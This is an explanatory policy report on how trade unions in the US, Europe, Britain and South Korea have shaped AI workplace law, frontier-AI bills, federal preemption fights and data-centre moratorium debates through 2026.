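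The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and seek damages and court orders. The penalty is $500 per violation, and a large company might find paying it cheaper than a careful review, unless it had dismissed hundreds of people in the same way. Employees have no explicit right to sue, but California's Private Attorneys General Act lets them claim some penalties on the state's behalf. National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* mentions this option for a surveillance law that Newsom signed on the same day, and employees may be able to use it under SB 947 too.

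A union contract can replace the law altogether if it explicitly waives the law and contains its own protection from algorithmic management. A union might use this to win stronger protection, such as a right of appeal, which the law lacks. However, the law does not specify how strong the contract's protection must be, so a weak union might give up the legal minimum for a small pay rise.

### Layoff notices, surveillance and jobs reserved for people

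Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026 together with several other bills that the state federation had sponsored. One of them, SB 951, would originally have required 90 days' notice of AI-related layoffs affecting 25 or more workers, or a quarter of the workforce if that was fewer. The final version gives workers no more notice than the 60 days California already required for layoffs of 50 or more employees, according to Mondaq's *Three New California AI Statutes*, but from January 2027 the notice must also describe the technology and the jobs it replaces. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs, the employer must write at the top that the notice is for "a technology displacement", as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains. The state will publish summaries.

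The employer decides whether AI was a substantial cause, and often has reasons to deny it. In 2025 New York added a box to its layoff form for employers to tick if automation had contributed, and almost none seem to have ticked it in the first year. California's requirement has more legal force, but officials would still struggle to disprove a company's claim that weak sales were the real cause.

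SB 951 also requires employers to report some cases of "technology hiring disruption", in which an employer stops filling jobs because technology has reduced the need for them, according to National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance*. These reports could be more useful than the layoff notices. The West Coast dock workforce shrank mainly because employers recruited fewer people, which a count of layoffs would not have shown.

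Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a national version in November 2025. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. The Labor Department would publish the results. The bill would give legislators better figures without restricting layoffs, which helps explain why senators from both parties could support it.

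The two surveillance laws signed in September are narrow. AB 1331 stops employers from monitoring staff in workplace bathrooms and lets workers leave tracking devices outside. AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer an employee's emotional state or collect data from the nervous system. So a call centre could not use AI to judge whether its agents sounded cheerful, unless a safety exception applied. Lawyers' summaries differ on what else AB 1883 covers. Some, including National Law Review's *California Governor Signs Array of Employment Bills, Vetoes Menopause Protected Category Bill*, list limits on facial and gait recognition, which others leave out. The same article says workers can sue under the law, but another summary contradicts this. Newsom asked the legislature to refine both laws, so employers may get more exceptions.

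Several unions also won laws for their own members, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). The nurses' union sponsored a requirement that licensed professionals, not AI, make clinical decisions. Unions of university and school staff won laws that bar the state's largest university system from replacing its faculty with AI and require public schools to employ people. The Communications Workers of America sponsored a rule requiring businesses to connect a customer with a human within 15 minutes of a request. These laws protect jobs much more directly than SB 947, which lets an employer replace its entire workforce as long as it doesn't use software to dismiss people for misconduct or poor performance.

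Shuler welcomed the September laws as "an essential step forward", won despite a corporate campaign that she said had cost millions of dollars. She contrasted them with a voluntary AI agreement that technology executives had signed at the White House the day before. In the same announcement, Chrissy Lynch, the president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, called California the first state to pass "meaningful legislation" on AI at work.

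An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in a way that discriminates against protected groups, and from using postcodes as a substitute for race. Employers must tell people when they use AI in recruitment, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Unlike SB 947, the law covers hiring. Workers can take a complaint to the state's human rights agency and then to court. But the law doesn't require a human to check the AI's decisions, and a worker dismissed because of a software error would have no claim under it unless the error was discriminatory or the employer had failed to disclose its use of AI.

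### Human operators in driverless vehicles

The Teamsters are campaigning for state laws that require autonomous vehicles to carry a human "safety operator" who can take over from the software. A bill in Massachusetts would require one in all autonomous vehicles, which would rule out driverless taxis. In California, legislators passed Teamster-backed bills for heavy autonomous trucks in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed both.

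The Teamsters oppose robotaxis on both jobs and safety grounds. In *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026), Teamsters vice-president Peter Finn says robotaxis are "designed to get rid of the driver" at the expense of public safety. After a robotaxi run by Alphabet's Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, Teamsters California pressed the state to suspend Waymo's licence. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked harder than an attentive human would have.

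The companies answer that human drivers kill and injure too many people to justify keeping them once the software is safer. Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, adds that trucking is dangerous and unhealthy for the drivers themselves.

The companies have the better evidence on robotaxis. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. The company studied its own product, in a few cities with mostly good weather, and serious crashes were rare enough to leave a wide margin of error. The study is also too small to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles and might have had none in that distance. Even with these limits, it is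 much stronger evidence than a single accident in Santa Monica.

The results for taxis do not apply to loaded trucks at motorway speed, which take far longer to stop and do more damage in a crash. Driverless trucks have also covered far fewer miles on public roads than driverless taxis. Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

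It is also uncertain how much a safety operator would help. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was watching a television programme on her phone. A requirement for trucks that the state would lift once a company had shown good results would fit the evidence, but a permanent one for every vehicle would mainly protect jobs. Legislators may think that is a good enough reason, but then they should compare the requirement with other ways to support drivers, such as payments funded by the vehicles' owners.

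### Unions and the state bills on frontier AI

Unions have been much less visible in the debates over state laws on frontier AI. The first important bill was California's SB 1047 in 2024. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, its developer would have had to test it for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut it down. The Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning organisation, co-sponsored the bill, and SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom asking him to sign it. He vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative.

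Their work led to SB 53, the transparency law that he signed in 2025. The Economic Security Project, whose Californian affiliate co-sponsored it, listed AI companies, researchers, celebrities and civil society groups among the bill's backers, but not unions. Some unions may still have supported it, since the list gives only types of supporter. It is also unclear whether any union formally backed or opposed SB 315, a frontier-AI bill in Illinois, or New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

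There is no sign that unions tried to defeat any of these bills. They most likely kept a low profile because they had other priorities. A state federation has a limited number of lobbyists and favours to call in, and the bills that the California federation celebrated in September 2026 all dealt with the use of AI at work or in health care. None would have applied to the training of a dangerous model. SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 shows, however, that a union could back a frontier-AI bill that offered its members no particular benefit at work.

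### The federal attempts to override state laws

Unions and AI-safety campaigners had a stronger common interest in stopping the federal government from overriding state laws. The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have threatened state rules for both employers and developers. Under the Senate version, states that enforced AI rules would have lost federal funds (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, moved to strike the moratorium from the budget bill, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

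Several unions had lobbied against the moratorium, as had the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a youth-led group that had co-sponsored SB 1047. The unions wanted to protect laws on hiring, monitoring and dismissal, and the campaigners wanted states to be able to regulate frontier AI while Congress did not. Many others also opposed the moratorium, including Republican state officials who disliked federal interference, so it is hard to judge how much the unions and campaigners contributed to its defeat.

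Preemption failed in Congress again that December. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reported in 2026 that Republicans had twice failed to attach it to unrelated legislation and now hoped to add it to a package of bills on children's online safety. President Trump had already acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the administration was slow to carry this one out. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May 2026 that the task force existed but that the Commerce Department had not completed its list of offending laws.

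Colorado still retreated from its AI Act of 2024, which would have required developers and employers to guard against discrimination by software used in important decisions, including hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Businesses had been trying to weaken the original Act since it passed, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

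On 20 March 2026 the White House proposed a framework for Congress to turn into law. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, and their control over the AI they bought for schools or the police. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), they could not regulate AI development or "unduly burden" the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without AI. The ban on regulating development would have threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the clause on use could have threatened SB 947. A California employer may generally dismiss a slow worker on a manager's judgement alone, so a company could argue that SB 947's duty to corroborate a computer's judgement was an undue burden.

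Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute argued against preemption at a Washington event that April. She said federal, state and local governments all needed to protect workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026). The federation also had supporters from both parties in Congress. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, wrote to Trump asking him to adopt the AFL-CIO's principles in federal AI policy, as FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House* reports. They pointed out that he could begin without new legislation.

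A draft bill published in June 2026 could have divided the unions from the safety campaigners. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to stop states from regulating how companies build AI for three years but let them keep regulating its use. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and submit to independent audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). SB 947 would probably have survived, while much of SB 53 would not. A union that cared only about workplace rules could have accepted this, but safety campaigners would have had to decide whether they preferred the federal audits to letting states go further.

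Trahan has since moved towards the states' position. Her later bill with Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act, would still have barred new state requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November 2026 she proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may be stricter. Obernolte had not signed on to the change by the end of that month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of the three serious federal proposals on frontier AI as of 4 December would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

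Technology companies still want a single national standard. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of an industry association, said that states define AI products differently and sometimes make conflicting demands, such as requiring age checks while restricting the personal data needed for them. He argued that the burden is heaviest for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would let the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposed even a three-year freeze on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

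Schruers's argument has some force for frontier AI, because a developer can't easily build a different model for each state. It is weaker for workplace rules, because employers already follow different state laws on minimum wages, sick leave and layoffs. A company with warehouses in California and Texas can have a manager review dismissals in one state and not the other.

As of December 2026, no federal statute broadly preempts state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which some state laws, such as Colorado's original Act, would be invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes that the agency has this power, and a court may have to decide. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January, which makes broad preemption unlikely for the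 next two years, although Trump could veto a bill that protected state laws. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, where the AFL-CIO's model bills will no longer need Republican votes.

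## Unions in Britain, the European Union and Asia

Most European workers already have a right to hear about AI before their employers introduce it, while American unions often have to fight for any such right. A 2002 EU directive requires employers above a modest size to inform and consult workers' representatives before making decisions likely to change work substantially. European unions want that consultation to start earlier and to cover software design, and they want legal limits on what the software may do.

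In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021 the employer has also had to pay for an outside expert when the council assesses an AI system. But the council's veto covers only monitoring. In January 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that an employer could let staff use ChatGPT without the council's agreement, because they used private accounts that the employer could not see into.

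### The AI Act at work

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both developers and deployers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, but these rules have little to do with employment. The strongest provision for workers is a ban, in force since February 2025, on AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their faces or voices. Employers may still use it for medical or safety reasons. A call centre in the EU generally could not use software to judge whether its agents sounded cheerful, though it could use the software on its customers. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

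The Act will also require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes most AI for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring people. The EU has postponed its rules for these systems until December 2027. Even then, the Act will give unions a right to be informed but not to negotiate.

Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* points out two more gaps. Some software that sets shifts or rates staff is too simple to count as AI, so the Act doesn't apply to it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions, but an employer can obey it and still set an unreasonable target.

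### The Platform Work Directive and its deadline

EU law gives its most detailed protection to drivers and couriers, whom California's legislators left out of SB 947. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers work that companies organise through apps, including cleaning, care and translation. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, courts must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The platform's software can count as evidence of control, according to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

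The directive also bans dismissal by algorithm. A person must decide whether to close a courier's account, even if the courier is self-employed. Platforms may not monitor private conversations, track people off duty or predict who will join a union, as Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) explains. They must also inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change automated monitoring or decision-making systems.

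Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, four of the 27, did so in time, according to an EUobserver count cited in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for delays over a different directive.

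The count is a poor measure of how well each country protects its workers. Spain and Belgium missed the deadline but had presumed platform workers to be employees since 2021 and 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. Estonia met the deadline with a law that its government had planned to keep to the required minimum. In dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026), a manager at Bolt, the Estonian ride-hailing company, welcomed the draft because the company's drivers would remain independent. Kaire Holts, who researches platform work, told ERR News in *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* that platforms had lobbied hard while workers' representatives seemed to be absent from the talks.

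Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, a union-linked research centre, was not especially alarmed by the delays in countries with recent or upcoming elections. She was more worried about the Czech Republic, where she thought the government might use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken employment law in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

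### What the European unions still want

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), to which most national federations in Europe belong, wants similar rules for all workers. In a December 2022 resolution, it called for a directive on algorithmic systems at work that would keep humans in control and strengthen unions' rights to information, consultation and bargaining. The resolution covers employers' use of these systems and does not call for a pause or limits on superintelligence.

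The European Parliament has largely taken the unions' side. In November 2025 its members called for people to supervise every algorithmic decision at work and for a ban on using data about workers' psychological state, location or personal communications, according to elDiarioAR's *La Unión Europea evalúa una ley para limitar los algoritmos*. A resolution followed in December, but Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026) stresses that it is only a request to the Commission, because Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself.

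The Commission has promised a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. Twelve union bodies and 22 employers' organisations answered its first consultation, and a second ended on 28 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push*. Officials proposed limits on monitoring and more transparency about automated decisions. According to Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii*, they had not decided by August whether workers should have an explicit right to contest an algorithm's decision. Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible commissioner, hoped to adopt the proposal in early December, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted it by 4 December.

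Unions fear that the final law will be weak. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union federations, told Demokraatti in *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) that the political climate could weaken it. Judith Kirton-Darling, general secretary of the European federation of industrial unions, wants the Act to tie public support for industry to enforceable standards on bargaining and training. She argues in *Europe's Industrial Tsunami Demands a Quality Jobs Act* (2026) that governments otherwise let companies restructure without involving their workers.

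Employers' groups reply that the AI Act and the GDPR already protect workers, and that another law would make European companies less competitive. The gaps that Social Europe describes are a good argument against the first claim. On the second, the same article cites an OECD experiment in which three German firms improved jobs by consulting workers and kept the productivity gains from AI. But three firms in a country used to consultation are too few to show what would happen elsewhere.

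Even a strong proposal would take years to reach a workplace. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in late 2021, five years before the deadline that most governments missed. Unions are also defending rights they already have. Six Uber drivers used the GDPR to obtain information about how the company's software matched and paid them, and a Dutch appeals court upheld their claims in 2023. Under the Digital Omnibus, a Commission plan to simplify EU digital law, a company could refuse such a request if the worker wanted the data as evidence in an employment dispute. Cases like the drivers' would become harder to win, according to a study for the European Trade Union Institute described in the netzpolitik.org article *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

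### The British unions' draft law

Britain left the EU before either law existed, and its unions have had fewer legal protections to build on. *Negotiating the future of work surveillance*, from the centre-left think tank IPPR, describes British law as giving workers little scope to influence an employer's decision to monitor them. In a separate IPPR survey, half of the workers said they had no say over AI at work.

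The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 47 unions with 5.3 million members, responded by drafting a law. In September 2023 it set up a taskforce, with an advisory committee that included unions, the technology industry's trade body and MPs from several parties. The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (Allen and Masters, 2024), written by two barristers, defines its terms and provides for enforcement in employment tribunals, whereas the AFL-CIO's eight principles leave definitions and enforcement to others.

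Most of the bill applies when an employer uses AI to make or support a "high-risk" decision, meaning one that could affect a person's legal rights or have a similarly significant effect. Before using the system, the employer would have to assess its risks to safety, equality, privacy and human rights, and consult the workers. The employer would also have to begin consulting unions at least a month before, and consult them again every year. Anyone harmed by a decision could demand a personal explanation and have a human reconsider it. Unions could also obtain the data employers collect about their members.

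Suppose a British warehouse worker loses his job because software ranked him low. If his employer had relied unfairly on a high-risk AI decision, the bill would make the dismissal automatically unfair, and British workers can usually bring such claims from their first day in a job. If he also alleged discrimination, the employer would have to prove that the system did not discriminate. An employer that had bought the software from someone else could defend itself by showing that it had audited the software thoroughly before using it.

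| | California's SB 947 | Platform Work Directive | TUC's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Takes effect in July 2027 | Four states met the deadline | Not law |
| People covered | Employees | People who work through platforms | Employees, other workers and jobseekers |
| Rule on dismissal | A person must corroborate a decision based mainly on software | A person must make the decision | Unfair reliance on AI makes it automatically unfair |
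| Role of unions | None, unless a contract replaces the law | Consultation before major changes | Consultation a month before use, then yearly |

The Conservative government did not adopt the bill, as Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like* noted soon after the bill was published. Labour won power in July 2024 and promised workers a right to consultation and negotiation over surveillance technology. It left the subject out of its main employment law and in 2026 opened a separate consultation, which closed on 30 September. Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* expects the result to include a duty to consult unions meaningfully. The government's definition of monitoring includes tools that make decisions from data about workers, so unions could gain much of the consultation they asked for in 2024. A duty to consult would not by itself give individual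 workers the right to an explanation or a human decision.

The TUC has since widened its demands from employers' decisions to the economics of AI. In a "worker first" strategy, it called for government action to protect jobs and published a poll in which 51 percent of the public were concerned about how AI and other new technology would affect their own jobs. Kate Bell, its assistant general secretary, told O'Connor of Workplace Journal that AI could have "transformative potential" but might also leave shareholders richer and jobs worse. The TUC also wants public research money to support technology that improves work. In a July 2026 consultation submission, the TUC (2026) argued that employers' use of AI was widespread but shallow, and had yet to deliver what its promoters promised.

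None of the bill's thirteen parts deals with catastrophic risk, a pause or superintelligence. The bill mentions model training only as one of the steps that an employer must describe in a risk assessment. In its press release for the bill, the TUC mentioned that OpenAI and Meta were about to release models capable of reasoning and planning. It treated this as a reason to act quickly on workplace law and did not ask for the models to be delayed.

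### Hyundai's workers and the Atlas robots

The clearest Asian dispute was over Hyundai Motor Group's plan to use humanoid robots. In early 2026 the company announced that it would put Atlas, a robot made by its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics, on its production lines, with the first due at its factory in Georgia from 2028. Hyundai's South Korean union does not represent the workers there, but it declared that it would reject robots on production lines "without an agreement with workers", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal*.

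A Korean legal amendment in force since March 2026 extended the right to strike to disputes over management decisions that affect working conditions. In June, Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that the union was ready to strike for job protection. Its members stopped work for 60 hours that summer, including their first full-day strike in a decade. Industry estimates put the lost sales at 2.3 trillion won, or about $1.7 billion, while the company's figure was "more than 1 trillion won".

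The union won much more on pay than on robots. It estimated that the settlement was worth 40.84 million won (about $29,000) per member in 2026. On technology, the company agreed to share information and hold further talks about jobs when it introduces new businesses. It also promised to hire 500 workers by 2028, equal to a little over 1 percent of the union's membership. The union did not win a veto over robots, and the reported terms contain no guarantee against job losses. Both sides accepted that the company needed robots and AI to compete. The deal was approved by 61.5 percent of voters, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*.

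Hyundai and the union postponed a decision on giving production workers a larger fixed monthly salary. These workers are paid partly by the hour, so robots could cut their income without eliminating any jobs. The two sides are discussing the change, which some experts fear would weaken the incentive to be productive, according to Lee's *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (2026). It would protect workers' income in roughly the same way as the 35-hour guarantee of 1960 did for West Coast dockers. The settlement concerns the use of machines in Hyundai's business and includes nothing on frontier AI or a pause.

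### The global federations and existential risk

Global union federations link national unions in the same industry. They cannot strike, but they can coordinate unions that deal with the same multinational company. In 2025 UNI Global Union, the federation for service workers, helped launch an alliance of content moderators. Moderators screen violent and abusive material for technology companies, often as employees of contractors in poorer countries. They want better pay, secure jobs and protection for their mental health.

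UNI's *Top 10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is one of the earliest union programmes on AI. The federation wants people to remain in command of AI and systems to record their decisions so that investigators can find out what went wrong. It would also ban assigning legal responsibility to robots, a clearer position than the AFL-CIO's later statement that harmful "AI systems" must be liable. UNI's tenth principle calls for an end to the AI arms race, including a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute has also campaigned for such a ban, but UNI's principles do not call for a pause or a ban on superintelligence.

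Several federations took a position on catastrophic risk in October 2023, just before the British government's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The TUC and two campaign groups organised an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the signers included the ETUC, UNI, the International Trade Union Confederation and the AFL-CIO. The letter's signers complained that the summit excluded workers and communities already affected by AI and concentrated on speculation about remote "existential risks". They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules.

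The signers objected to who was included in the discussions and which harms came first on the agenda. They did not argue that frontier AI was safe or that governments should leave it alone. Safety campaigners could agree with them about the companies' influence, but would dispute the word "remote".

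## Data centres: why construction unions oppose a moratorium

American unions have disagreed most openly about data centres. Construction unions want to keep building them, while the country's largest nurses' union wants Congress to halt construction. The AFL-CIO has sided with the construction unions.

### Who wants to stop construction

Data centres quickly became unpopular. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys in which opposition to local data centres rose from 49 percent in March 2026 to 61 percent in July. In another poll, opposition was 75 percent in August.

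Some unions share residents' concerns about electricity bills, water and noise. AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution for the public employees' union's August convention, warns that water utilities, where some of the union's members work, will come under pressure to meet data centres' demand. But a town can deal with much of this without a ban. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), a guide for officials who want to restrain the industry, covers limits on noise, water use, energy use and subsidies as well as temporary moratoriums.

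Other opponents worry more about the jobs that AI may take than about the data centres themselves. *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), an article in the far-left newspaper Workers Vanguard, suggests that people fight data centres because they have few other ways to act against AI. That seems right, since residents can speak at a planning hearing but have no say in OpenAI's decisions.

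A halt to construction also appeals to some people who want a pause in AI development. Companies train frontier AI on many thousands of specialised chips, which need large sites and as much electricity as a city, so building fewer sites would eventually mean smaller training runs. A building ban is also easier to enforce than a limit on training, because inspectors can see construction under way but can't tell from outside what software a finished data centre is running.

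This coalition could easily break up, because a company that paid for its own power and water might satisfy the neighbours without giving pause supporters anything.

### The Sanders bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes a series of AI laws. The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers sites of more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, if they have liquid cooling or supply 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack of computers. An operator therefore couldn't avoid the ban by claiming that such a site wasn't for AI.

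Congress would have to meet several conditions before it lifted the moratorium:

- The federal government would review and approve AI products before their release.
- Policies would prevent job losses from AI and share the companies' wealth with the public.
- New data centres would not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and local communities could reject them.
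- New data centres would create union jobs, with apprenticeships and project labour agreements, which set pay and conditions for everybody on a building site.

Sanders was therefore offering construction unions much more of the work, but only after a halt with no end date. Nobody knows how to guarantee that AI won't displace workers, so if Congress took that condition literally, it might never lift the ban.

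Safety is central to the bill. Its findings quote the 2023 letter that called for a pause and the Statement on Superintelligence, and cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

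Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it if they want the new Congress to consider it in January.

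### What the union leaders said in April

Sanders promoted his plan at a press conference with union leaders on 16 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) found that only two of the half-dozen or so leaders had explicitly supported a slowdown. Axios reported that Sanders was bringing them together to press Congress for a moratorium, which could suggest that they all wanted one.

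| Leader | Words on AI or data centres | Position on the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Jamie Brown, National Nurses United | Growth of data centres is "a public health crisis, an environmental crisis" | In favour; her union endorsed the bill |
| Sara Nelson, Association of Flight Attendants | "we got to slow down and have some regulation in place" (in an interview) | For a slowdown; her union has not formally endorsed the bill |
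| Liz Shuler, AFL-CIO | "We are here to sound the alarms on AI" | Did not endorse it in April; against it in June |
| Shawn Fain, United Auto Workers | "Human beings have to come first in this equation" | Did not endorse it at the event |
| Randi Weingarten, American Federation of Teachers | Wants "the human being" to be "in charge of society" | Did not endorse it; said so in May |

"We did not call for the moratorium", Weingarten told reporters in May. She said her union was calling for "protections and safeguards" and deferring to the AFL-CIO for the time being. One of the union's affiliates, the American Association of University Professors, had endorsed the moratorium. Her answer was about data centre construction, so it doesn't contradict her union's support for a pause in AI development.

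### The electrical workers and the alliance with OpenAI

The construction unions were much more united. In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) sent a memo urging its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on building data centres. IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026) points out that members also work for electricity companies and make transformers, switchgear and batteries, so a ban would affect members beyond those on building sites. The union's toolkit for contacting Congress also includes a request for strong labour standards on data-centre projects.

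Unions have had more influence in the states. *Labor Unions Shape State Data Center Policy Debates* (2026), by the sheet-metal contractors' association SMACNA, says unions influenced or helped defeat restrictions in Illinois, Pennsylvania, Colorado and Maine. The contractors also profit from data centres, but other reporting supports part of the claim. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports that unions lobbied against proposed standards in Illinois and against a moratorium in Maine, which the governor later vetoed. The Illinois case shows that unions sometimes oppose regulation short of a ban.

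Technology companies value this support because an electrician who lives nearby is more persuasive at a council meeting than a visiting executive. Mike Monroe, the chief of staff at North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), told Bloomberg Law that "it's helpful to have us in the room". The Associated Press' *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) reports that the unions also repeat the companies' argument that America is in a race with China for AI supremacy. In April, Shuler had criticised the race to advance AI at all costs.

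On 28 September several of these unions formally allied with the industry. The American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) describes itself as the first nationwide coalition of labour and business on data centres. Its members include the unions of electrical workers, plumbers and pipe fitters, sheet-metal workers, iron workers and insulators. OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and its data-centre company QTS also back it. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance wants to agree standards for data centres with state and local officials in 2027, and hopes to avoid moratoriums in return. It has chosen Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina for its first campaigns.

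The companies had reason to look for allies, because friendly governors were changing their minds. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" (very large) data centres. Greg Abbott of Texas, who had courted the industry for years, halted approvals in August. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania tightened his state's rules the same month.

In the alliance's own poll in Ohio, 67 percent had an unfavourable opinion of data centres and 18 percent a favourable one. Opinion reversed when the pollsters described data centres whose owners promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. This suggests that many opponents object to the terms on which data centres are built rather than to AI, although voters may not believe the same promises from a company.

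Ohio's unions had already faced a campaign for a ballot measure to ban all data-centre construction in the state. The Cleveland Building and Construction Trades Council's *Statement of Principles on Data Centers* (2026) blames a "politicized misinformation campaign" and calls for regulation instead of broad bans. No reliable national count of the data-centre measures on the November 2026 ballot seems to be available. Many Democrats attacked Republicans over data centres, but the congressional results are a poor substitute because voters had many other reasons for their choice.

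### The convention compromise

AFL-CIO delegates debated data centres on the convention floor in June 2026. Shuler told Mueller afterwards that they had resolved not to set workers against communities and had agreed on a "unified approach". The delegates set out this approach in a short part of Resolution 7, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026).

Delegates demanded that companies use American union labour to build, operate, guard and maintain data centres, and to make the equipment for them. They also said operators should pay their fair share of energy and water costs, conserve both and disclose what they are doing. They left each state to decide what taxes are fair, but said that a state offering tax breaks should consider whether they come with labour standards and a way to recover the money from a company that breaks its promises.

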